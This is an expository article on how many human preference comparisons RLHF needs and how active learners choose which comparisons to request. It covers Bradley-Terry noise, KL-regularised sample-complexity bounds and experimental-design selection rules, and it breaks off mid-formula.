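# Query complexity and active selection of human feedback in RLHF

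## What is being counted when we ask how much feedback RLHF needs?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs instead of a reward that engineers specify in advance. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace it to work from 2011 on preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers its goal from statements that one behaviour is better than another. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is now one of several stages of post-training, which turns a text-predicting model into a usable assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its role as mainly teaching style and other preferences that are hard to quantify, while newer methods train on tasks whose answers a program can check.

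Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor that costs about $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries, and expects buyers to discard a good part of the early batches. AI models now supply many preference judgements far more cheaply, but Lambert reports that frontier laboratories still treat human ones as a competitive advantage. It therefore matters how few human judgements are enough. Published answers are hard to compare because they differ in what they count and in the quality they aim for.

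### One prompt from start to finish

A comparison is one request for a person to say which of two responses to the same prompt is better, together with the person's reply. "Query" and "label" mean the same thing here. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), gives an example from a public dataset. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that as of its last update it was Cyril Ramaphosa, and adds that political positions change and the user should check. The person comparing the two answers prefers GPT-4's.

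In the standard pipeline, both responses come from the model the developer wants to improve. This model has already learned to imitate good answers and serves as the base model, or reference policy. A "policy" is a language model seen as a rule for producing responses.

The developer then trains a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer replaced by one that yields a single score. For each pair of answers in the dataset, training raises the score of the preferred answer and lowers the other, until the scores predict people's choices reasonably well. Finally, the policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. This stage needs prompts but no human labels. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, used 31,000 prompts for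 it.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name, DPO, which drops the separate reward model and computes a reward from the policy itself. A response scores high if the policy has become more likely to produce it than the base model was. Training adjusts the policy directly until these implied scores predict the human choices. This simplifies the computation, but DPO still trains on comparisons that people have to supply.

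### From rewards to choices

Both routes usually rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden reward r and that people choose according to

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The margin of a compared pair is the difference between its two rewards. The formula gives A a 50% chance of winning at a margin of 0, 73% at a margin of 1, and 95% at a margin of 3. Adding ten points to every reward changes none of these numbers, so comparisons can reveal only differences between rewards.

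The formula also includes label noise, the randomness in an answer that remains however much the learner knows. If a hundred people are asked about a pair with margin 0, they will split roughly in half, and so will a hundred more. When the margin is large, the answer is predictable, so the learner gains almost no information from it. Statisticians measure this information with Fisher information.

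InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had the same margin and labelers answered independently according to the formula, that rate would imply a margin of about 1.6, and even a perfect reward model could predict only 84% of individual choices. In practice, margins vary between pairs and labelers differ in taste, so these figures are only a rough guide to how noisy the signal is.

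### Prompts, responses, labels, rounds, computation

InstructGPT's reward model was trained on 33,000 prompts. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. The dataset therefore contains between 198,000 and about 1.2 million comparisons, depending on how many responses labelers ranked for each prompt.

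Comparisons from one ranking give less information than the same number of comparisons requested separately. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons, but 19 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of the 362,880 possible orders, so the comparisons partly repeat each other. The OpenAI team ran into this problem when it shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset and the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

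By contrast, a recent Google DeepMind experiment used 200,000 training prompts and obtained one label for each from a simulated labeler (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*). In the online method, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt and the labeler sees two of them. Each batch of 64 labeled prompts comes with another 64 prompts that also get 16 responses each but no labels. A full run therefore uses 200,000 labels, 6.4 million responses and 3,125 rounds of collection.

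The number of rounds of labeling deserves more attention than it usually gets. A simulated labeler can answer 64 questions and wait for the model to update before answering more. If a vendor delivers labels weekly for six weeks, the learner can revise its queries only about six times. A method that saves labels by updating thousands of times may lose part of that saving with so few rounds.

The computation needed to generate responses, score them and retrain the model is measured separately from feedback. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separately counts prompts received, requests for feedback, and samples drawn from the model. These counts can differ widely, since a learner may generate many responses to one prompt, request feedback on two of them, and skip the next prompt.

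Query complexity is the number of comparisons a method must request to reach a stated quality. A learner that sees a million prompts and requests one comparison for each of 5,000 of them has a query complexity of 5,000. *Sample complexity* is a looser term that can refer to any kind of data, such as prompts, responses or labels, depending on the context. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (2023) and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) both treat query complexity as a separate measure because human feedback is expensive. The second paper counts only the pairs that go to a person.

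### What counts as good enough

Much of the theory assumes a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of d numbers, called features, that a language model computes from each prompt and response. Reward-parameter error is the distance between the estimated weights and the true ones. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that after n comparisons the ordinary fitting method reduces this error to roughly √(d/n), if one measures distance along the directions that the data cover.

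Even so, the same paper constructs cases in which the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 in expected reward, for every n above 1. This happens because the distance gives little weight to responses that rarely occur in the data. Such a response can have a score that is both badly wrong and the highest, and a policy that picks the top score will then pick that response.

Engineers more often report the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. In 2022, InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on labelers from the training set and 69.6% on labelers outside it. Label noise keeps the maximum achievable accuracy well below 100%, and misjudging a near-tie counts the same as misjudging a dangerous answer.

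Reward lost instead measures how much worse the policy's response is than the best available one. The result depends heavily on whether one takes the average prompt or the worst. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses the worst prompt, and gives an example in which all prompts but one resemble each other. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels on randomly drawn prompts, the learned policy has a 90% chance of getting the odd prompt wrong and the other 999 right. It then loses about 6.9 units of reward on the worst prompt and 0.007 on the average prompt. The average is the sensible figure to use if the odd prompt asks for a limerick, but the worst-prompt loss is more sensible if it asks about a drug dose.

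Regret is the total reward lost during learning, compared with always acting optimally. It is a suitable measure when users receive the system's responses while it learns. It matters much less when paid labelers read the responses and only the finished model is released, because a learner that tries many poor responses early has high regret but may still end with a better policy than one with lower regret.

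Experiments usually measure performance by win rate, which Asghari and colleagues compute as the average probability, over 1,000 held-out prompts, that the labeler prefers the trained model's response to a baseline's. Win rate depends heavily on the baseline. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but to GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt only 71% of the time. Large improvements on prompts that the model already wins also barely change the win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raising the reward margin from 3 to 6 increases the win probability only from 95.3% to 99.8%.

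### How far the policy may move

Developers rarely maximise the learned reward outright. The reward model is reliable only near the responses it trained on, and a policy that wanders off will find its errors. The usual target is the KL-regularised objective:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base model)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the base model's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement, so a smaller β allows more of it. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the best policy under this objective is the base model's distribution with each response's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and the results rescaled to sum to one. DPO inverts this formula to compute rewards from probabilities.

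Suppose a prompt has one excellent response, with a reward of 1, that the base model produces once in 10,000 tries, and every other response has a reward of 0. The formula then gives the following targets. The last column is the coverage coefficient, which is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the base model.

| β | Target probability of the excellent response | Coverage coefficient |
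|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.027% | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 69% | about 6,900 |
| 0.05 | 99.998% | about 10,000 |

With β = 1, the penalty for moving away from the base model is so large that the target policy rarely uses the excellent response either, so a learner that never finds it loses little. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) builds on this effect. Regularisation limits how many times more likely a response can be under any candidate for the best policy than under the base model. For rewards between 0 and 1, that ratio is at most e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 but about 485 million at β = 0.05, too large to be useful.

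When β is small, the learner has to find the excellent response. Foster and colleagues interpret the coverage coefficient as roughly the number of draws from the base model before a high reward appears by chance. In the example, 10,000 draws give a 63% chance of seeing the excellent response, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000. A learner that sends every pair to a person would need 15,000 comparisons for those 30,000 draws, nearly all of them between two worthless responses. If it could instead generate the 30,000 responses without human feedback and identify the few worth asking about, most of the work would move from labelling to computation.

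### What an active learner decides

A passive learner draws its comparisons at random or takes them as they come, while an active learner uses what it has learned so far to decide what to ask. That decision has up to three parts.

- Which prompt to ask about. Das and colleagues let the learner search the whole pool of prompts, which is how it can find the odd one among the thousand.
- Which two responses to show. In the active method of Asghari and colleagues, an estimate of the reward model's own uncertainty guides this choice.
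- Whether to ask at all. The learner of Ji and colleagues receives prompts in whatever order they arrive, forms a pair, and sends it to a person only if its uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold.

Liu and colleagues add the choice of labeler, since people differ in expertise and care. Which of these decisions the learner controls is separate from how it ranks its candidates. For instance, selecting prompts from a fixed pool of responses cannot create a better response. "Better than random" can mean better than random prompts, random pairs or always asking.

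### Online collection need not be active

In offline collection, all responses come from one fixed model, normally the base model, while in online collection they come from the policy as it changes during training. Either can be done with or without selecting among the responses.

| | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Label random pairs from the base model | Select pairs from a fixed pool of base-model responses |
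| Online | Label whatever pairs the current policy produces | Select pairs from the current policy, or push it towards unfamiliar responses |

Asghari and colleagues test four methods, which cover three of the four cells. The offline method collects all its labels on base-model responses. The periodic method retrains after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, and collects the next ones on the improved policy's responses. The online method updates after every batch but shows the labeler two of the 16 responses at random, so it is passive. Only the fourth method, information-directed exploration, selects the pair. In their headline result, it matches offline training on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. This tenfold reduction in labels therefore includes whatever online collection contributes without selection.

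Theory suggests this contribution can be large. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses online DPO with no active component. Each round moves the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more relevant responses and is more informative. To reach a parameter error of ε, the online learner needs a number of labels proportional to C × ln(1/ε), provided its batches are large enough. Here C is a form of coverage computed from features; it never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be much smaller. A learner limited to base-model responses needs at least C × 1/ε² labels in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, C is multiplied by about 4.6 for the online learner and by 10,000 for the limited one.

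But C appears in both expressions, and it can be huge when the base model almost never produces the best response. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call online DPO "passive exploration" for this reason in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, and prove that it can fail with only two possible responses. For a suitably bad base model, there is a fixed chance that every policy it produces stays at least 1/8 short of the optimum until the number of comparisons exceeds ½ × e^(1/(8β)). That is 259 comparisons for β = 0.02 and about 134,000 for β = 0.01. Online collection speeds up learning about responses that the policy already produces occasionally, but it does little to find the one-in-10,000 response. Deliberate selection has the most to offer in finding such rare responses.

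## How many comparisons does RLHF need without active selection?

Take one prompt with two responses, A and B, and suppose that people prefer A with probability p. A developer asks n people independently and goes with the majority. The share of votes for A averages p, with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n), and the majority is wrong when that share falls below one half. A normal distribution has 5% of its mass more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so a majority that is right 95% of the time needs

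n = 1.645² × p(1−p) / (p − ½)².

This comes to 65 labels if people prefer A 60% of the time, and about 6,800 if they prefer it 51% of the time.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small margin m moves p away from one half by about m/4, and p(1−p) stays close to ¼. The formula then simplifies to n ≈ 10.8/m². A 60% preference corresponds to a margin of 0.41 and a 51% preference to a margin of 0.04, which is about ten times smaller and so takes about a hundred times as many labels.

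A developer who accepts a shortfall of ε can ignore near-ties with margins smaller than ε, because choosing the worse response loses only the margin. The hardest remaining pair, with a margin of ε, takes about 10.8/ε² labels, which is 1,080 for ε = 0.1 and 108,000 for ε = 0.01.

If each of InstructGPT's 33,000 reward-model prompts were treated separately, it would take 2.1 million labels to identify the preferred response in one pair per prompt when labelers split 60–40. The developer would still know nothing about the next prompt. RLHF is affordable only because a label on one pair also gives information about other pairs.

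### Pooling the answers

A linear reward makes this pooling explicit. Let θ be its unknown weights and, for a compared pair, let z be the features of A minus the features of B. The margin is then θᵀz, and A wins with probability p = σ(θᵀz). Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences.

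The Fisher information matrix measures how tightly the answers pin down the weights:

I = Σ p(1−p) zzᵀ, summed over the comparisons.

Each comparison adds information only along its own feature difference z. The amount grows with the square of z and shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable, since p(1−p) falls from 0.25 at a margin of 0 to 0.045 at a margin of 3. With a single feature and n repeats of one near-tied pair, the information matrix reduces to n/4, so the estimated margin has a standard error of 2/√n. Requiring the margin m to be 1.645 standard errors from zero again gives n ≈ 10.8/m².

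With d features, the same n answers are used to estimate d weights. In large samples, if each squared error in the predicted margins is multiplied by its p(1−p), the sum over the dataset is d on average. The typical margin error is therefore proportional to √(d/n).

Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 features for LLaMA 7B. With that many features, and a margin of about 1 for every compared pair, reaching a typical margin error of 0.5 would take about 83,000 comparisons. Reaching an error of 0.25 would take four times as many. If the margins were all about 3, an error of 0.5 would take about 360,000 comparisons, because each answer is more predictable. These figures assume fixed features, whereas developers usually retrain the whole network. They may also be too high, since Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to occupy far fewer dimensions than are available.

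Zhu and colleagues prove a version that holds for finite n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the typical margin error on the compared pairs is at most a constant times

κ × √((d + ln(1/δ))/n),

plus a small term if the fit penalises large weights. Here κ is the inverse of the smallest p(1−p) that the assumptions allow. It enters because the guarantee has to hold even for a dataset made up entirely of lopsided pairs. It is about 5 if margins never exceed 1, 22 for a limit of 3, 150 for a limit of 5 and 22,000 for a limit of 10.

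The number of comparisons in this bound grows with κ², but in the large-sample calculation it grows with κ at worst, so part of the penalty comes from the proof technique. The rest reflects a real loss of information in the worst case. For example, a pair that 95% of people judge the same way provides less than a fifth of the information of a near-tie with the same feature difference.

### What the data never compare

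Suppose one feature measures politeness, and the two responses in every compared pair are equally polite. Every z then has a zero in the politeness position, so any politeness weight fits the comparison results equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind will not help determine it. This is harmless if responses to the same prompt never differ in politeness, since the weight then never affects a choice. It becomes a problem when the trained policy starts to produce responses that do differ.

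The effect is milder when a feature differs in only some of the comparisons. If the two responses differ in politeness in only one comparison in a hundred, the standard error of the politeness weight is about ten times what it would be if they differed in every comparison.

Zhu and colleagues therefore bound the reward that a policy loses by multiplying the margin error by a second quantity, Λ, which is large when the best policy's responses point in directions that the data rarely cover. They also replace the ordinary method with a pessimistic learner, which values each policy at the lowest reward consistent with the data and so avoids responses whose high scores rest on little evidence. In the four-response example where the ordinary method never gets closer than 0.1 to the optimum, the pessimistic learner's loss shrinks as 1/√n.

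They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss smaller than order Λ√(d/n) across all problems with that coverage. Guaranteeing a loss of at most ε therefore takes on the order of Λ²d/ε² comparisons. With pooling, the total grows with d rather than with the number of prompts, but it still grows as 1/ε², as in the one-pair calculation.

When labelers rank several responses, the fitting method also matters. InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into pairs and fitted the reward model to the pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that this method converges to the right weights, but that fitting the probability of the whole ranking gives estimates with lower variance in large samples, without requiring more labels.

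### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

So far the policy has picked whichever response has the highest estimated reward. Near a tie, a tiny error in the estimate can switch this policy completely from one response to the other. The best policy under the KL-regularised objective changes more gradually. If the base model produces A and B equally often, the target probability of A is σ(m/β), and a small error in the estimated margin m shifts this probability only slightly.

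Near the top of a smooth objective, the loss is proportional to the square of the error. For these two responses, an error of e in the margin causes a loss of at most about e²/(8β). With n labels on a near-tied pair, the squared error averages 4/n, so the expected loss is about 1/(2βn). At β = 0.1, an expected loss of 0.001 takes about 5,000 labels. A policy that picks the apparent winner needs about 116,000 labels in the worst case to reach the same expected loss.

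Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, extended this reasoning to many prompts and responses. They bound the loss by the mean squared reward error divided by β. Their learner collects labels in two rounds and does not select among responses. It first labels pairs from the base model and fits a reward, then labels pairs from the policy that this reward implies and refits on everything. Leaving out constants, the two rounds need

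- D² × e^B × ln N / β² comparisons on base-model responses, and
- e^B × ln N / (βε) comparisons on the improved policy's responses.

N is the number of meaningfully different reward functions under consideration. For a linear reward, ln N is roughly proportional to d. B is the range of the rewards, and the factor e^B is another form of κ. D² measures coverage by comparing the largest squared reward error on any response with the average squared error on the base model's own responses.

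They also prove that for β below ¼ and ε below 1/256, some problems require any algorithm to use on the order of ln N × min(1/(βε), 1/ε²) comparisons. An algorithm can therefore achieve the 1/ε rate only when the permitted shortfall ε is smaller than β. The table uses ε = 0.001 and D² = 100 and omits the factors e^B and ln N.

| β | First round, D²/β² | Second round, 1/(βε) | Unregularised rate, 1/ε² |
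|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The first round is easy to overlook because its size does not depend on ε. But it requires most of the comparisons unless ε is below β/D², and for a linear reward with d features, D² is around d even with the best possible data collection. With d = 4,096 and β = 0.1, the first round needs about 410,000 comparisons before the omitted factors, and the 1/ε term is larger only when the shortfall ε is below 0.000024. The upper and lower bounds agree on the rate in that range, but few developers would ask for such precision.

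Theorems about directly observed rewards are more complete, but their sample counts can't be read as numbers of comparisons. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives noisy ratings of base-model responses. With S prompts, A possible responses and coverage coefficient C, the learner needs about SAC/(βε) ratings under strong regularisation and SAC/ε² under weak regularisation, and no method can do much better in either case. Both counts are proportional to C, which was about 6,900 at β = 0.1 for the one-in-10,000 response described earlier, so rare responses still take many ratings to learn about, even with the faster rate in ε.

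Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies tasks with many steps and known rewards. The samples are observed transitions from one state to the next, not comparisons. The number of samples needed is of order 1/(ε × max(ε, β)), multiplied by terms for the size and length of the task, so the two rates again meet where ε is about β.

Liu's analysis also shows a limit of the fast rate. In the 1/ε rate, ε measures distance from the regularised optimum, which keeps some probability on worse responses to stay close to the base model. If a developer wants the best response and uses the KL term only as a tool, the regularised optimum must itself come close to the best reward. With 1,000 responses that the base model produces equally often, keeping it within 0.01 of the best reward would require a β of about 0.0014. That is smaller than an ε of 0.01, so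 the rate returns to 1/ε².

### Learning online without an exploration bonus

Many learning algorithms add a bonus to the estimated reward of unfamiliar responses so that the learner tries them. A greedy learner uses its current estimate without a bonus. In each round of the method in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, the learner samples one response from the current policy and one from the base model. A labeler compares them, the learner refits the reward by maximum likelihood, and the new policy is the KL-regularised optimum for that reward. Although the learner is greedy, its policy still samples responses at random.

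The paper proves that total regret on the KL-regularised objective grows only as log T over T rounds. Average regret per round is then about (log T)/T, so reaching an average regret of ε again takes 1/ε comparisons, up to a logarithmic factor. Without regularisation, the standard lower bound on total regret is √T.

*When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) gives a shorter proof that shows where the exploration comes from. The loss in any round is at most 1/β times the mean squared reward error, measured on responses from a policy between the learner's and the optimal one. For rewards between 0 and 1, regularisation keeps the probability of each response under any candidate policy within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the base model, so any two candidate policies differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). Data collected under an earlier policy therefore always carries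 some information about the responses a later policy prefers.

Maximum-likelihood fitting keeps the total squared error over past rounds below a constant times ln(NT/δ). The error in round t is then at most about e^(2/β) × ln(NT/δ)/t, and summing 1/t over T rounds gives a factor of about ln T.

The bound in the main theorem of *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* includes a factor of e^(1/β), but Wang and colleagues traced the constants through the proof and found e^(2/β)/β. For rewards that span a range R, the exponent becomes 2R/β, so the hidden constant is exponential in R/β. Lopsided comparisons add a separate factor that grows exponentially in R alone.

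The original paper's offline theorem has explicit constants, so we can calculate its guarantee. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate reward functions, all data come from the base model, and the developer wants a shortfall of at most 0.01 with 95% probability.

| β | e^(2/β) | Comparisons that the theorem guarantees are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 119,000 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 1.8 million |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 78 trillion |

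The last row's figure of 78 trillion comparisons is so large because the proof allows for the most extreme probability ratios that the regularisation permits. Actual ratios can be far smaller, as with the coverage coefficient of 6,900 in the earlier example, so a learner may not need that many comparisons. At β = 0.1, the theorem is therefore not useful for estimating the size of a real dataset.

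Some of the exponential growth in the number of comparisons comes from greedy learning rather than the learning problem itself. Xie and colleagues proved an exponential lower bound for online DPO, which learns greedily. For comparisons with rewards between 0 and 1, Wang and colleagues prove that a learner with an exploration bonus has regret of order d/β or √(dT), whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how long new data can keep differing from the predictions of a learner that has fitted all earlier data. For a linear reward, d is close to the number of features.

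Their own greedy bound does not depend on this dimension, so it is better than the bound for the bonus when e^(2/β) × ln T is smaller than d. With 100,000 rounds and a dimension of 4,096, and ignoring constants, that happens when β is above about 0.34.

Logarithmic regret cannot be improved much. In *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study K possible responses with observed rewards instead of comparisons. They prove that regret must grow at least as fast as K log T/β under strong regularisation, and as fast as √(KT) once β falls below about √(K/T). An algorithm with a bonus comes within logarithmic factors of both lower bounds.

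Two small simulations, neither involving a language model, mostly fit this picture. Wang and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with three prompts, three responses and observed rewards, and varied β from 2 down to 0.0005. The greedy learner had much lower regret at large and moderate β, while the learner with the bonus had lower regret at small β. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* reports simulated comparisons with six responses and β = 1, in which the two approaches performed almost equally and the greedy learner ended slightly behind.

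### If only the top response matters

Developers sometimes use a reward model only to pick the best of several finished responses, in which case the probabilities that a policy gives to the others don't matter. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, measures only the reward lost by choosing the response that the fitted model ranks first. By this measure, about log(1/ε) base-model comparisons are enough offline, and the total regret of a greedy online learner stays below a fixed limit however long it runs.

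When people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, a majority vote on that pair needs 65 labels for a 5% chance of picking the wrong response, 130 for 1%, 229 for 0.1% and 332 for 0.01%. Below 1%, each tenfold reduction in error takes about 100 more labels, because the margin of preference stays fixed as labels accumulate. At a 51% preference, the same reduction takes about 10,000 more.

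Kang assumes that, for every reward function the learner considers and on essentially every prompt, the best response beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. Kang defends this as a restriction to differences that users can notice. The assumption is plausible for a short list of distinct candidates, but much less plausible for everything a language model could write, because the base model gives some probability to countless paraphrases of the best answer, and their rewards will be almost identical.

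A developer who cannot tell such paraphrases apart loses almost nothing, so it may matter little in practice that the assumption fails. But the proof of the log(1/ε) rate depends on the assumption, and without it, separating near-ties again adds to the number of comparisons needed.

### How many labels projects use

Published datasets range from tens of thousands to tens of millions of comparisons. InstructGPT's (2022) held between 198,000 and about 1.2 million, and Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2 (2023). NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has just over 40,000 human-labeled comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2 (2025) was trained on 26 million pairs, but AI models did most of the curation under human guidance. Frontier labs seldom publish comparable figures for their current models.

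None of these totals shows how many comparisons were necessary. They fall in the range where the linear calculation gives moderate margin errors, and far below the number the greedy theorem requires at small β. Either real problems are much easier than the worst case or the policies remain well short of the optimum, and the totals alone don't show which.

Under the square-root law, returns diminish: doubling the labels reduces the typical margin error by only 29%. Older experiments give mixed evidence on how soon this matters. Meta's team reported in 2023 that the accuracy of Llama 2's reward models was still rising at the end of its data collection. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou et al., 2024) found that larger and more varied datasets improved reward models, but that sampling more responses per prompt during policy training soon stopped helping. A reward model scored those responses, so the plateau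 is weak evidence about the value of more human labels.

Individual labels can also be far more or less informative than the average. Suppose only 1,000 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons involve a difference in politeness. Doubling the information about politeness would take another 100,000 comparisons if pairs were collected at random, but about 1,000 if the learner could request pairs that differ in politeness.

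## How does an active learner choose which comparison to request?

An active learner scores the comparisons it could request and asks for the one with the highest score. The published scoring rules serve different goals and can select completely different comparisons.

Suppose the reward is linear in two features of a response, accuracy and politeness. Earlier labels covered accuracy well and politeness poorly. The learner estimates the accuracy weight at 2 with a standard error of 0.1, and the politeness weight at 1 with a standard error of 0.5. It can ask a person to compare the responses in one of four pairs, each from a different prompt.

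| Pair | First response's lead in accuracy | First response's lead in politeness | Estimated margin | Likely range of the margin | Predicted chance that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase pair | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.18 to 0.22 | 55% |
| Politeness pair | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 1.0 to 7.0 | 98% |
| Trade-off pair | −1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 to 3.0 | 62% |
| Accuracy pair | 4 | 0 | 8 | 7.2 to 8.8 | 99.97% |

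The likely range is the estimate plus or minus two standard errors. In the trade-off pair, the first response is more polite but less accurate, and the learner's estimates do not show whether the politeness makes up for the inaccuracy.

The learner's choice depends on what it looks for: it picks the paraphrase pair for the prediction closest to 50%, the politeness pair for the widest range, the trade-off pair for the most doubt about the winner, and the accuracy pair for the largest predicted margin.

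### Experimental design

Classical experimental design starts from the information matrix H of the earlier labels. In the example, H is diagonal, with entries 1/0.1² = 100 for accuracy and 1/0.5² = 4 for politeness. The weights that fit the data reasonably well form an ellipse around the estimate, five times as long in the politeness direction as in the accuracy direction.

D-optimal design maximises the determinant of the information matrix, which minimises the area of this ellipse, or its volume when there are more than two features. A comparison with feature difference z multiplies the determinant by

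1 + p(1−p) × zᵀH⁻¹z.

Here zᵀH⁻¹z is the squared standard error of the pair's margin, and p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. The gain is large when the margin is uncertain and the outcome is hard to predict. One label raises the determinant by 37% on the trade-off pair, by 4% on the politeness pair, and by less than 0.01% on either of the other two.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) recommend D-optimal selection for neural reward models. They apply it to the input features of the network's last layer and take p from the current model.

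G-optimal design minimises the largest standard error among the learner's predictions. In the example, the largest error is 1.50, for the politeness pair. A label on that pair would reduce this error only to 1.47, while a label on the trade-off pair would reduce it to 1.29. Both margins depend heavily on the politeness weight, but people's answers about the trade-off pair are much less predictable and so provide more information about that weight.

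The selection rule of Active Preference Optimization, the method of Das and colleagues, is simpler. For each prompt x, the learner finds the two responses a and a′ with the largest value of

‖φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′)‖ in the H⁻¹ norm, that is, √(zᵀH⁻¹z) with z = φ(x,a) − φ(x,a′),

where φ gives a response's features. It then picks the prompt whose best pair has the highest value, requests the label, refits the weights and updates H. Apart from a small term that keeps H invertible, the score is the standard error of the pair's margin. This explains how the learner finds the one odd prompt among a thousand similar ones. The two responses to that prompt differ in a direction that the other comparisons barely cover, so their standard error stays high until the learner asks about them.

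In the example, the rule selects the politeness pair. H discounts each past comparison by its p(1−p), but the score does not apply this discount to the candidate, even though the learner can already predict 98% of people's answers to it. If the estimated weights stayed the same, the learner would ask about the politeness pair roughly 330 times before that pair's standard error fell to 0.4, matching the accuracy pair's. About 43 labels on the trade-off pair would achieve the same reduction.

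This disadvantage depends on how large the margins are. If no margin exceeds 1, p(1−p) lies between 0.20 and 0.25, so leaving it out of the score hardly matters.

### Designs computed in advance

The learner can also choose all its comparisons before it receives any labels. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) compute what share of the labels each question should receive, where a question is a pair or a longer list of responses to rank. The calculation uses only the features, so it doesn't depend on the answers.

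The method relies on an extension of the classical Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem. When the learner optimises these shares and leaves p(1−p) out, the shares that maximise the determinant (D-optimal design) also minimise the worst prediction variance (G-optimal design). With d features, at least one optimal design uses no more than d(d+1)/2 different questions, however many are available. This limit is 3 questions for two features but about 8.4 million for 4,096, so it does not guarantee a small set of questions for a large model.

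Without any earlier labels, the optimal fixed design for the four example pairs splits the labels equally between the politeness and accuracy pairs. Their feature-difference vectors are long and nearly perpendicular, which is ideal if every answer is equally noisy. But if the estimated weights are right, people would agree about the winner 98% of the time in one pair and almost always in the other, and a fixed design cannot be adjusted for this because it doesn't use the answers.

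In *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) also choose the whole dataset in advance. They argue that waiting for a labeler's answer before choosing each new pair is impractical. With a fixed design, a developer can send out all the pairs together and fit the reward model once, which suits a vendor that delivers labels in a few large batches.

Their assumptions also limit how much the design can lose by ignoring predictability. The feature vectors and the weight vector have length at most 1, so no margin can exceed 2. Even the most lopsided pair has a p(1−p) of about 0.105, or 42% of the value for a tie. The example's margins of 4 and 8 fall outside this range. Whether a fixed design is wasteful in practice therefore depends on how often people find one response obviously better.

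Scheid and colleagues also explain why a learner should not simply compare the responses it thinks are best. If two excellent responses have almost the same features, their feature difference z is small, so the labeler's answer gives almost no information about the weights. If the aim is an accurate final reward model, showing a labeler a poor response does no harm and can be more informative.

### Near ties

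Uncertainty sampling, an old method for training classifiers, picks the item whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. In the example, it picks the paraphrase pair, at 55%. But the learner has already estimated that pair's margin to within 0.02, so a label there would be nearly useless.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine closeness to a tie with uncertainty about the margin. Their greedy rule picks the pair with the largest value of

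confidence width − |estimated margin|,

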